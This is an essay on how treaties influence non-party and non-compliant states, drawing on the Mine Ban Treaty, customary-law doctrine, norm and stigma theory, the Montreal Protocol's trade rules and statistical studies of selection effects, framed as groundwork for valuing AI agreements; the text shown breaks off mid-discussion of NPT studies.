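# How treaties affect states that stay outside them or break them, and what this means for valuing AI agreements

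## Treaties and the states outside them

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds only the states that consent to it. It may also influence states that stay outside it, and a well-known example is the United States' policy on landmines. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, outlaws the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches or approaches them. The United States never joined, saying it still needed such mines on the Korean peninsula, but for about 25 years it did much of what the treaty requires. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that it produced no new mines, transferred none before 2024 and used them in one isolated incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It also led the world in funding mine clearance.

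The United States never fully matched the treaty's terms. In 2014 the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, judged that the country had "largely complied" without being a party, but added that it had until then reserved the right to use mines. US restraint has also weakened. The United States transferred mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and in a December 2025 memorandum the Department of War (2025) dropped geographic limits on their use. Still, for decades the country did much of what the treaty requires while refusing to be legally bound by it. The treaty may or may not have caused some of this restraint.

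### How states join and leave

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules. To join most large treaties, a state's representative signs the text and the state later ratifies it, which establishes its consent to the obligations. Between signing and ratifying, the state has only a limited duty not to do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends if it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The treaty's obligations start when it enters into force, on a date or condition set in the text.

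The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 122 countries signed the mine ban treaty on 3 December 1997 and that it entered into force on 1 March 1999. The Campaign is the coalition that pushed for the treaty and now monitors it, so it is an advocate as well as a record-keeper. A state that joins after the treaty's entry into force does so by accession, which combines signature and ratification in one step.

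A state that leaves a treaty must follow the treaty's own terms. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, for example, a state must give six months' notice and cannot leave while it is fighting a war. After leaving, a state still has any duties that international law imposes on it separately. These duties come mainly from customary international law, the rules that bind states because they are general practice accepted as law. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent, but a rule written in a treaty can still come to bind outside states as custom.

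### What the usual estimate leaves out

A common way to value a proposed treaty is to multiply three quantities: the chance that states adopt it, the degree to which members comply, and the effectiveness of compliance, or how much good it does. Suppose a proposed mine ban has a 50% chance of adoption, members would comply 80% of the time, and full compliance would prevent 50% of the injuries that their mines cause. The expected benefit is then 20% of those injuries prevented.

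That product measures the treaty's direct effect, which is the change it produces through adoption, compliance and the effectiveness of the rules members follow. It leaves out any effect on states that don't join. The estimate stays the same if the ban leads a state outside it to stop laying mines, or provokes one into laying more.

Multiplying by four-fifths to account for violations is also crude, because it treats the remaining fifth as though the treaty had no effect on the states concerned. A government that breaks a ban secretly and on a small scale may do far less harm than it would have done without the ban. An open violation might do more harm than the estimate allows, if other members learn from it that they can break the rule without consequences. And when adoption fails, the product is zero, even though years of negotiation could have changed what governments do, for better or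 worse.

The indirect effect is the change, good or bad, that a treaty produces in non-parties (states it does not legally bind) and in non-compliant states (parties that break it while it still binds them). Both the direct and indirect effects have to be measured against the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the treaty. The simple product for the direct effect leaves this out, so it counts the good conduct of members who never wanted the weapon as an effect of the treaty.

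### Who the outsiders are

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists 162 states as members of the Mine Ban Treaty. A year earlier, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines counted 166 members and 31 states outside the treaty. Lebanon has since joined and five members have left, so 35 states are now outside it. These states differ in how they relate to the treaty, and some of the actors that matter most are not states.

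| Actor | Legal position | Examples under the Mine Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| State that never signed | No obligation under the treaty unless it accedes | United States, Russia, China, India, Myanmar |
| Signatory that did not ratify | Must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose | Marshall Islands from 1997 to 2025; none today |
| State that withdrew | Free of the treaty once the notice period ends | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania (December 2025), Finland (January 2026), Poland (February 2026) |
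| Party in violation | Every obligation still applies | Ukraine, Greece |
| Firm or armed group | Cannot join; answers to national law, where a state has passed and can enforce it | Armed groups in Colombia, Mali and Myanmar |

The first three rows all cover non-parties, but their conduct varies widely. The Marshall Islands took 27 years to ratify after signing, and nobody would model it the way they model Russia. States that never signed also differ from one another. Myanmar's armed forces have laid mines in every year since the Campaign began reporting in 1999, while Laos, with the same legal status, has announced that it will voluntarily file the kind of transparency report that members owe. An estimate that applies one allowance to all non-parties would not describe any of these states accurately.

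Ukraine is a non-compliant state, not a non-party, even though it notified the United Nations in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and the other members rejected the move at their meeting that December, as Abramson reports. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has acquired, produced and used antipersonnel mines, including types that drones deliver. Greece is also non-compliant, but its breach is much smaller. It missed a 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpile and has still not finished. A compliance rate that counts each of them as one violator does not show how much their breaches differ.

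Armed groups and firms cannot join the Mine Ban Treaty, which admits only states, and the Vienna Convention covers only agreements between states. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reports that armed groups used antipersonnel mines in ten member countries and three non-members between mid-2024 and October 2025. Improvised mines, which such groups often make themselves, caused 2,077 of the 6,279 casualties the Campaign recorded for 2024, more than any other type of device. A treaty affects armed groups and firms mainly through member governments, which are supposed to make the banned activity a crime. More than 50 members of the Mine Ban Treaty have not passed adequate laws to do this.

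### Norms, stigma and other reasons for restraint

A norm is a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, and it can exist with or without a treaty. Stigma, which is stronger, is the social discredit attached to a practice and to those who engage in it. A government that files a treaty report late violates a norm, but it attracts little of the stigma attached to laying mines around a village.

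A norm has influenced a government when the expectation itself, or the disapproval that would follow a breach, changes what the government does. Sanctions, threats and bribes can produce the same conduct. If a donor makes aid conditional on a country destroying its mines, and the country destroys them, the money may fully explain why. The useful test is what would happen if the payments stopped. The answer is often unclear, because governments tend to use threats and payments to promote conduct they already think right.

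A government may also give up a weapon because it has better ones. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces told Latvian Television that his forces did not use antipersonnel mines because far more efficient weapons were available. Latvia was a party to the treaty at the time, so an outside observer would naturally have credited the treaty. Fourteen months later its defence minister joined those of Estonia, Lithuania and Poland in recommending withdrawal. The treaty may still have contributed, because the commander also said that his forces had worked towards the more efficient weapons in recent years, and a ban on mines is one reason an army might do so.

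The American case shows that a state's restraint can have several causes. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, attributes US restraint partly to the stigma the treaty created and partly to its ban on assistance. Most US allies are members, and members may not help anyone do what the treaty prohibits. If American forces wanted to lay mines in a joint operation, their partners could be unable to take part, which would be a practical problem even for a commander unaffected by the stigma.

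The assistance rule therefore produces an indirect effect without relying on a norm. So does a trade restriction that a treaty's members impose on outsiders because the treaty requires it. But if a government would have made the same threat or offered the same bribe without the treaty, the result is not an effect of the treaty, direct or indirect, and should be left out of an estimate of the treaty's value.

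The United States is a party to the Amended Mines Protocol of 1996, which restricts mines without banning them. The Department of War memorandum cites this protocol as the reason that mines US forces scatter from a distance must be detectable and must destroy or deactivate themselves. The protocol also limits transfers. Some US conduct that looks like voluntary respect for the Mine Ban Treaty may therefore be compliance with a treaty the United States did join.

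### The treaty, the campaign and the older norm

The mine ban treaty drew on an older body of rules, and a public campaign pressed governments to adopt it. Some of the effects attributed to the treaty came from those rules and the campaign.

The treaty's preamble, reprinted in the Dutch treaty gazette, the Tractatenblad (1998), bases the ban on older principles of humanitarian law: armies do not have an unlimited choice of weapons, must not cause unnecessary suffering, and must distinguish civilians from combatants. Governments had already applied such ideas to mines in a 1980 protocol, but a paper from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, describes that protocol as putting the needs of armies ahead of civilian lives. The protocol restricted mines "where feasible" and banned none outright.

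Several nongovernmental organisations began discussing the problem of landmines around 1991, and six of them founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. Governments adopted the treaty in September 1997.

Given that timeline, the treaty seems to explain less of the American record. Amnesty International USA dates the last US use of antipersonnel mines to 1991 (apart from a single munition in 2002), the last exports to 1992 and the last production to 1997. The treaty was adopted in 1997, so it did not cause the export moratorium that began in October 1992. The organised campaign is also a doubtful cause of the moratorium, since it was founded that same month, though earlier lobbying may have contributed. Only the end of production came late enough for the treaty to be a plausible cause.

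The treaty may still have helped sustain a restraint that it did not begin. The United States fought several wars after 1999, and a moratorium that rested on domestic policy alone could have lapsed in any of them. Showing that the treaty had this effect would require separate evidence about why the restraint lasted.

How the credit is divided affects what to expect of the next treaty. If the campaign had most of the effect, a campaign that never produced a treaty might have achieved much the same. If the older norm did, a treaty on a subject without such a norm starts at a disadvantage. The treaty's text also adds some things of its own, such as a deadline for destroying stockpiles and the duty not to assist. These influences can't be fully separated, because campaigners organised around the demand for a treaty and then used its text to hold governments to account. But a valuation should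 count only what the treaty adds to the campaign and the older norm, rather than the combined influence of all three.

Two questions remain. The first is whether treaties change the conduct of states that never joined them, or that joined and then broke them. The second is whether anyone estimating the value of an agreement between states to limit the development or use of AI should count any such change. Even a real effect may be too small or too uncertain in direction to alter the estimate, and what held for landmines may not hold for software that private companies build.

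## How a treaty can influence a state that has not joined

Lawyers and political scientists have described several ways a treaty might change what a non-party does. The treaty's rule may become legally binding on non-parties too. A non-party may have to justify a practice by standards it already accepts, or may lose standing among other governments. Members may stop supplying it with parts, money or cooperation, and people inside the country may judge their leaders by the treaty. Most cases involve several of these effects, but each depends on different conditions and leaves different evidence.

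### Law: how a treaty's rule becomes custom

Article 38 of the United Nations convention on the law of treaties allows for a treaty's rule to bind states that have not joined the treaty, as customary international law. A lawyer who claims that such a custom exists has to show that states generally behave as the rule requires (state practice) and that they do so believing the law obliges them to (*opinio juris*).

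A treaty rule can match custom for three reasons, according to the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The treaty may write down a custom that already exists, complete one that was starting to form, or begin a practice that states later accept as law. The difference matters for valuing a treaty because, if the custom already existed, the non-party had the duty before the treaty, which at most made it clearer.

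The leading case on how a treaty can create a custom is the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969). West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed over how to divide the seabed between them. A 1958 convention set the boundary at an equal distance from each coast, unless the neighbours agreed otherwise or special circumstances applied. West Germany had not joined the convention, and an equidistant line could give Denmark and the Netherlands seabed in front of the West German coast. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the rule had since become custom and applied to West Germany anyway.

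The Court agreed that a treaty rule can become customary law, but it set demanding conditions. The provision must be suitable as a general rule of law. State practice must be extensive and nearly uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. States must also act in a way that shows they believe the law requires that practice. The Court added that very wide membership in the treaty might be enough, even if little time had passed, provided that the specially affected states had joined.

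The Court found the equidistance rule weak on every point. The convention put agreement between neighbours first and equidistance second, and it let members opt out of the provision through reservations. Lawyers in the case cited some fifteen boundaries that governments had drawn by equidistance, but the Court gave them little weight. Over half of the states concerned were members of the convention or soon became members, so they were presumably applying the convention. The others might have chosen equidistance because it was convenient. The Court reasoned that even a much larger number of such boundaries would not have settled the matter, because governments almost always follow many practices, such as diplomatic ceremony, without feeling legally bound to do so.

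Customary law is hard to detect when a country simply doesn't use a weapon, because the absence of mines, for example, doesn't show whether a government thinks the law forbids them. A military manual, a court filing or a statement by a government lawyer that treats the rule as binding would be better evidence.

Courts sometimes find enough evidence that a treaty rule has become custom. *Customary International Law through Treaty Consensus* (Enabulele, 2024) describes a Caribbean dispute in which the International Court of Justice applied several articles of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea to Colombia, a non-party, because it found that they reflected custom. This is harder to show for a ban on a weapon that powerful armies want to keep. The Mine Ban Treaty allows no reservations and its prohibition is absolute, so it avoids two of the defects the Court found in the equidistance rule.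 But the United States, Russia, China and India have not joined, and each could claim to be specially affected. Countries with mined farmland could claim the same, and the 1969 judgment does not explain how to choose between these claims.

A state can also avoid being bound by a custom if it objects while the custom is forming and keeps objecting afterward. This is called the persistent objector rule. According to the International Law Commission, the state must object clearly, make its objection known to other states and maintain it, and it must prove that it did so. Objecting after the custom has formed is too late. Silence can count as acceptance if the state knew of the practice and had reason to respond. The Commission left open whether objecting has any effect against peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart.

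Observers can therefore look for objections from states that stay outside a treaty. On the day that negotiators adopted the nuclear ban treaty in July 2017, the United States, Britain and France jointly announced that they would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. This suggests their lawyers thought it was at least possible that the treaty could come to bind them through customary law. The announcement is weak evidence of real worry, though, because such a statement takes almost no effort to make.

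As the American lawyer Richard Baxter pointed out in 1970, wide membership in a treaty can also make it harder to prove that its rules have become custom. Members' conduct towards each other may only reflect the treaty, so the best evidence of custom comes from states outside it, and fewer of these remain as more states join. Thirlway (2017), in *Professor Baxter's Legacy*, concludes that a rule's popularity in treaties seems to reduce its chances of becoming a provable custom. The problem affects even the ban on the use of force. Nearly every state has accepted that ban by joining the United Nations, so it is difficult to find enough practice that does not rest on the UN Charter, as Pobjie (2024) notes in *Baxter's Paradox & the Customary Prohibition of the Use of Force*.

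Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. James Crawford, whose 2013 lectures Thirlway discusses, proposed presuming *opinio juris* when a treaty has very wide membership, and leaving unwilling states to rely on persistent objection. Thirlway would instead count only the non-members, because members' practice can't help to prove the custom. He thinks it may be enough if 85% of non-members follow the rule, however few they are. For the Mine Ban Treaty, which has 35 states outside it, that would mean about 30 states. He would also count how members behave towards non-members, since a treaty usually leaves its members free in their dealings with outsiders. This would not help with landmines, because members of the ban promise not to transfer mines to anyone.

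Thirlway notes an odd consequence of his own approach. If a custom based on the practice of states outside a treaty binds only those states, a state that withdraws from the treaty may be bound by neither the treaty nor the custom. If such a custom existed for mines, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states, which have left the mine ban treaty, would now be freer to use mines than a country that had never joined. But he also observes that no recorded dispute between states has depended on Baxter's paradox, so it may have little practical importance.

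### Argument: having to answer in shared terms

According to political scientists, treaties can exert most of their influence without their rules becoming binding. Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes a life cycle of norms. First, committed individuals and organisations, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade governments one at a time. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades quickly to many others. Eventually it may become so familiar that officials follow it without debate.

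Governments adopt the norm for different reasons before and after the tipping point. Before it, a government usually needs pressure at home or real persuasion. Afterwards, it may go along because its neighbours have, or because its leaders want others to regard them as legitimate. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. For landmines, they point to May 1997, when about 60 states supported a ban. They add that some states matter more than others because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them.

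A treaty can speed up a cascade by defining precisely what the norm prohibits and by giving governments a public way to take sides. The theory predicts that a state outside the treaty will face growing pressure as others join, but it does not explain well why a determined holdout would give in. Tipping points are also easier to identify afterwards than to predict. Many signatures at once may not be evidence of a cascade, since so many governments signed the mine ban on the same day because the signing ceremony was held then. Stronger evidence would be governments that changed their position after others had, without a change in their own security or domestic politics that could explain it.

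Adam Bower deals more directly with the holdouts in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017). He treats a new ban as part of a larger body of law that its opponents already accept. The United States, for example, rejects the Mine Ban Treaty but accepts one of the older principles behind it, the duty to distinguish between soldiers and civilians. An American official who wants to keep mines can't easily dismiss the harm to civilians, because the United States has said for decades that it matters. The official has to argue that the mines are militarily necessary in a particular place, or that self-destructing mines are not indiscriminate.

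Each answer limits what the government can do without contradicting itself. If it says it needs mines for Korea, it will have trouble explaining why it has laid them in Africa. If it defends only mines that destroy themselves, it gives critics an argument against its older ones. Over time, a government may narrow its practice to fit its justifications, even if it offered them only to deflect criticism. Bower tests the theory mainly on the landmine record.

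The clearest evidence of this process would be a government passing up a militarily useful option because it conflicted with the government's earlier statements. Internal memoranda would be the best source. Public statements are less informative because a government can choose its policy first and find legal language to justify it later.

Governments can also change their justifications. The United States cited Korea for years as a reason to keep using mines, then dropped the geographic limits on their use. A justification may also make a practice more secure. If other governments come to accept self-destructing mines as a responsible alternative, states that use them will have safer mines but also a stronger justification for keeping them. That could still save lives, but it is not the result the treaty's supporters wanted.

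### Status: stigma and how states respond to it

A treaty can influence a state that has not joined by embarrassing it, which is different from persuading it. The sociologist Erving Goffman studied how people live with stigma, and international relations scholars have since applied his work to states. The thesis *Stigmatisation in international relations*, which examines relations between Russia and the West, divides stigmatisation into stereotyping, labelling, separation and loss of status. A weapons ban can supply the label by declaring the weapon unacceptable, and it visibly separates members from other states. Whether an outsider also loses status depends on how other governments treat it.

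States respond to this treatment in different ways. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, identifies three:

- Stigma recognition: the state accepts the standards of those who condemn it and tries to live down its reputation. Her example is Germany.
- Stigma rejection: the state denies that it has done anything deviant. Her example is Austria, which other European Union governments isolated diplomatically in 2000 after a far-right party entered its government.
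- Counter-stigmatisation: the state turns the mark into a source of pride and claims to be better than its critics. Her example is Cuba.

Only recognition leads fairly directly to the conduct that a treaty's supporters want. A state that rejects the stigma may still change something, for instance by redesigning a weapon so that the ban does not cover it. Counter-stigmatisation may entrench the practice further. Adler-Nissen also argues that because governments disagree about what conduct is normal, an attempt to stigmatise can discredit the states that make it. The thesis on Russia and the West adds evasion to her list, and secret use of a banned weapon seems to be an example of it.

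Her three examples show how states can respond, but not how often a ban would produce each response, because none of them concerns a weapons treaty. When a government denies laying mines, or insists that its devices are not antipersonnel mines, this suggests that it expects the label to harm it. The evidence is not conclusive, because armies also hide minefields for tactical reasons.

Stigma depends on an audience whose opinion the state values, and that audience may be small or divided. *When Stigmatization Fails* examines the attempt to stigmatise Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Many governments isolated Russia diplomatically and imposed sanctions, yet Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The article attributes the failure partly to how hard it was to keep a committed group of states together and partly to penalties that were too light. It also gives some weight to Russia's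 efforts to discredit its critics.

Russia was an especially difficult target, so the case does not show that stigma never works. But stigma had one advantage in 2014, because Russia had broken a rule it claimed to accept, the rule against taking territory. A state that has not joined a weapons ban can always reply that it never agreed to the rule, which weakens its critics' case.

### Supply: parts, money and cooperation

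A treaty can also make a practice harder to carry out, whatever the non-party's government thinks of it. States that join a weapons ban usually promise not to sell the weapon or help anyone use it. They then pass laws that stop their own companies from exporting the weapon or its components. Banks and pension funds may refuse to invest in producers, and allied armies may decline to join operations that use the weapon. The non-party then has to pay more, find another supplier, make the item itself or do without.

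A treaty can also influence firms that it does not legally bind, because they fear damage to their reputation. A manufacturer in a state that has not joined may give up a small weapons contract rather than risk losing foreign investors or customers. Some companies in countries outside the ban on cluster munitions have stopped making them, although falling orders may be part of the reason.

The effect of losing supplies from member states depends on who else can provide them. Suppose firms in member states make 70% of a fuse that a non-party's factory needs, and they stop selling to it. If the remaining suppliers can expand quickly, the factory pays somewhat more and production continues. If they can't, and the factory has no substitute, its output could fall by as much as 70%. An estimate therefore has to consider both the members' share of supply and how easily other suppliers could replace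 it.

Landmines are poorly suited to this kind of pressure because they are cheap and simple. Armed groups that make improvised mines from common materials don't need an arms company. A ban may also move production from member states to places where governments supervise it less. Pressure through supply should be stronger when a product requires parts or skills that few countries have.

Supply effects are better documented than stigma. Company reports, export licences and procurement prices can show that a supplier withdrew and what the buyer did next. They often don't show why the supplier withdrew, and a company that closes an unprofitable line has an incentive to present the decision as a matter of principle.

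### Domestic politics: a standard for people inside the country

A treaty can influence a state that has not joined because people within that state can still use it. Legislators can copy its definitions into a bill, ask ministers why their country has not joined, or refuse to fund a weapon that most allies have given up. Military lawyers and diplomats who already favour restraint can cite the treaty in internal debates. Voters and campaigners can use its deadlines and reporting rules to compare their country with others. Officials can also adopt some of a treaty's practices without taking on its obligations. Laos, for example, promised to report voluntarily under the Mine Ban Treaty.

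Research on the domestic effects of treaties has concentrated on states that joined them. Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), argues that ratifying a human rights treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give people grounds to sue and encourage them to organise. People in a state that has not ratified a treaty generally can't sue under it, except where domestic courts apply customary law. In the *Paquete Habana* case of 1900, for example, the US Supreme Court held that customary law protected coastal fishing boats from capture in war. Where people can't sue, the treaty's supporters depend on persuasion, budgets and elections.

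If domestic politics explains a country's restraint, the parliamentary record should contain traces of the treaty, such as a bill that borrows its wording or a minister citing it to explain a decision. Policy should also shift when different parties take power, even though the treaty and the country's military situation stay the same. American landmine policy has shifted this way repeatedly, tightening under some presidents and loosening under others.

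Those swings also show how fragile the influence is. A new administration can drop a restriction that was only its predecessor's policy, whereas a state that has ratified a treaty must at least give notice before withdrawing. The influence also depends on people being able to criticise the armed forces safely. It is likely to be weaker in Russia or Myanmar than in the United States, so evidence from American politics is a poor guide to a treaty's effect elsewhere.

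### A contrast: trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

Some treaties put direct pressure on non-parties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. Its Article 4 required members to stop importing those chemicals from non-parties, and then to restrict imports of products containing them. The protocol also restricted exports to non-parties. A country that stayed outside therefore risked losing a market for its goods and a source of chemicals it still needed.

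The restrictions put pressure on states to follow the treaty's control measures as well as to join, because a state could be exempted without joining. Members could trade as usual with a non-party if their meeting found that it fully complied with the measures and had submitted data to prove it.

Members of the Montreal Protocol could continue to trade controlled chemicals with each other during the phase-out while denying that trade to outsiders. Joining therefore brought a commercial benefit, which grew as more countries joined. A weapons ban such as the Mine Ban Treaty affects supply differently, because its members can't sell mines to anyone, including each other, but may trade with non-parties in everything else.

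Trade restrictions can influence a non-party even if its leaders don't care about the ozone layer, their reputation or consistency, and an analyst can estimate their effect from trade figures. But they only work if the treaty's members have large markets and customs officials who can recognise the product. They also work largely by getting non-parties to join. Every state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, so most of what the restrictions achieved shows up as wider adoption. An estimate that also counted it as an effect on non-parties would count the same benefit twice.

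The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-members under Article 4, so its success is poor evidence that a treaty without trade restrictions can influence outsiders. Article 4 does not explain all of that success, because richer members also paid for poorer ones to switch chemicals and manufacturers developed substitutes.

### Do states adjust only when it is cheap?

Rationalist scholars, who explain state behavior by interests and power, doubt that law, argument or stigma achieves much by itself. In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that much of what lawyers call custom reflects coinciding interests or pressure from stronger states. They re-examined the history behind the *Paquete Habana* case and concluded that navies tended to spare fishing boats only when they had little military reason to seize them. On this view, a non-party that gives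 up a weapon probably had little use for it.

The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the North Sea boundaries when it refused to infer a sense of legal duty from conduct that had other obvious explanations. Goldsmith and Posner extend that doubt to customary international law in general.

Rationalists can still allow for some influence. *How Different Are Treaties and Modern Customary International Law* quotes an argument by Pierre-Hugues Verdier and Erik Voeten that a state may obey a customary rule because breaking it would set a precedent that could weaken a norm the state values. A government that wants others to keep mines away from its soldiers might avoid using them for this reason, even without moral conviction. The argument applies best where the state benefits from everyone else's restraint, and poorly to a government that wants the weapon and doesn't mind if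 its rivals have it too.

Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas help form states' interests, reply that the amount a state loses through restraint can change. If a ban leads an army to train without mines for twenty years and buy other weapons, it will lose little by giving up mines. Someone who measured the loss only at the end of that period would conclude that the army had never needed them. A treaty can also make using a banned weapon more damaging to a state, by creating stigma and leading allies to withhold cooperation. Constructivists also ask why governments that supposedly act only on interest spend so much effort on denials and legal justifications.

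This reply has force, but if any restraint that looks easy can be credited to a treaty that made it easy, no evidence could count against the treaty. The claim needs evidence from the years between the treaty and the restraint, such as a defence ministry that bought a substitute because of the ban, or planners who treated mines as unavailable. The Latvian commander's remark about more efficient weapons is at most a hint of such evidence.

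The two views' predictions differ most when a state has more to lose by not using a weapon. On Goldsmith and Posner's view, a non-party facing a serious war would take up the weapon about as soon as it became useful, whereas constructivists predict that it would hesitate for longer than the military situation warrants, use less of the weapon than it could, or settle for an inferior alternative. Peacetime behavior can't show which view is right, because both imply that a government will forgo a weapon it has no occasion to use.

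## Telling a treaty's influence from what states would have done anyway

Rationalists and constructivists disagree about why a state holds back, but both need to know what it would have done without the treaty. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually compare members with non-parties. This comparison can mislead for two reasons. Governments choose whether to join, so the two groups probably differed before the treaty existed. The treaty may also have changed the non-parties, in which case their conduct doesn't show how states behave without one. Political scientists have debated the first problem since the 1990s. The second is less familiar but matters more for measuring indirect effects.

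### Easy treaties and willing members

States tend to join treaties that require what they already meant to do, which is called a selection effect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) raised this problem in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, in response to scholars who had noticed that states usually comply with treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. Those scholars inferred that enforcement matters little, and that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or events outside a government's control. Downs and his co-authors accepted the compliance record but rejected the inference, because governments rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

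They illustrate the mistake with a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need to rehearse. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75%, and a neighbouring district has not. She attends fifteen concerts in each, counts few wrong notes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra with little time to rehearse may have switched to easier music. Similarly, we can learn little from a high compliance rate without knowing how hard the treaty was to obey.

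They measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating what states would have done from the situation at signing, or by projecting the earlier trend forward, and admit that both methods are crude.

By this measure, several famous arms agreements required little change. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers, but the Americans were building none at the time and the Soviets could finish the ones they had started. The SALT II agreement of 1979 allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%, so each government could have kept to it while building much of what it had planned. The later START agreement cut warheads by about 40%, which looks much more demanding, but the Soviet Union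 collapsed at about the same time, so its Cold War building programme is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the agreement.

Downs and colleagues were also sceptical about the Montreal Protocol. They cite research which concluded that it codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make, and most of the cuts in chlorofluorocarbon emissions came before ratification. Governments tightened the protocol's limits several times after 1987, so this doubt applies most strongly to the first version.

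None of this shows that treaties have no effect. The 1996 article argues that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because they give members more reason to cheat. In its model of two states that each start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of suspending it permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. If this is right, a non-party would be expected to follow a treaty only where it gives up very little by doing so, unless members find some other way to put pressure on it.

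Selection also determines which states remain outside. If the governments that care least about a weapon join a ban, those that want it most will be over-represented among the non-parties. When these states keep using the weapon, the treaty will seem to restrain only its members, even if it has no effect on either group.

### Did the treaty constrain its members or screen them?

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) tried to measure the selection effect in one case. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons had found in 2000 that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. But the Fund usually urges a country to accept Article VIII only after it has removed most of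 its restrictions. The article may therefore screen for countries that have already changed their policies, without constraining them afterwards.

Von Stein's data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share imposing restrictions began to fall about four years before signing, from 70% to 31%. Once she allowed for economic conditions, countries in those four years behaved much like countries that had already signed. They behaved best in the year of signing and somewhat worse later. Even long before they signed, eventual signatories were less likely to impose restrictions than countries that never signed.

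Ordinary statistical controls can't remove a difference that nobody has measured, such as a finance ministry's conviction that open markets are good policy. Von Stein therefore jointly estimated which countries sign, when signatories impose restrictions, and when non-signatories do. Her model allows unmeasured factors to affect both signing and later conduct. With that correction, she estimated that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in its first year without them, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect estimated with the standard method.

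Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise damages a government's reputation, the governments that make it will mainly be those that expect to keep it. Some of them will later face a crisis they didn't foresee, and the promise may then stop them from imposing restrictions they otherwise would have.

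They also object to the statistics. Von Stein's model contains a variable that perfectly identifies countries after they have signed, so its estimates would not settle on the right answer however much data she had. When they ran her model without the correction for hidden factors, the estimated effect in the first year was 13.7 points. Their version with the correction gave 9.8. Most of the drop from Simmons's original figure therefore came from other choices, chiefly how to account for the time since a country last imposed restrictions.

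Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looked similar beforehand. They followed countries over six-year windows and paired only those with the same average record of restrictions in the first four years. They also matched on economic conditions and on signs of commitment to open markets, such as freedom of investment flows. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to impose restrictions.

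The margin of error on that figure runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so it is compatible with von Stein's 13. The method also matched only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, because most non-signatories had been very unlikely to sign and made poor comparisons. And matching can't correct for convictions that the data don't reflect. Simmons and Hopkins make a good case that von Stein overstated the bias, but their own result doesn't show how much bias remains.

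The two sides also interpret the years before signing differently. Von Stein takes the early fall in restrictions as a sign that countries signed because they had already reformed. Simmons and Hopkins reply that a government may reform early because it intends to sign and wants to be sure it can keep its word, so the early change could be an effect of the treaty. Von Stein points out that a government building a reputation in advance would have little reason to relax soon after signing. This counts in favour of her reading, though it doesn't rule out that some of the reform was made in anticipation of signing.

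If Simmons and Hopkins are right about even some of those countries, Article VIII influenced states it didn't yet bind. Anyone comparing signatories with non-signatories in those years would then mistake the treaty's influence on non-signatories for how they would have behaved without it.

### Estimating the effect of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty

The same dispute surrounds the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It lets five members keep nuclear weapons and requires the rest to forgo them and accept international inspections. Its effect is harder to study than Article VIII's, because countries hide their nuclear programmes and few have ever built a bomb. In *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Bressler notes that six of thirteen statistical studies linked the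 treaty to less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), using data for 1970 to 2000. They estimated how willing each country was to join the treaty, then matched members with non-members that were similar in this and other respects. Each observation was one country in one year, so the same country could appear as a non-member in 1975 and a member in 1985. According to CSIS's report of their results, the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

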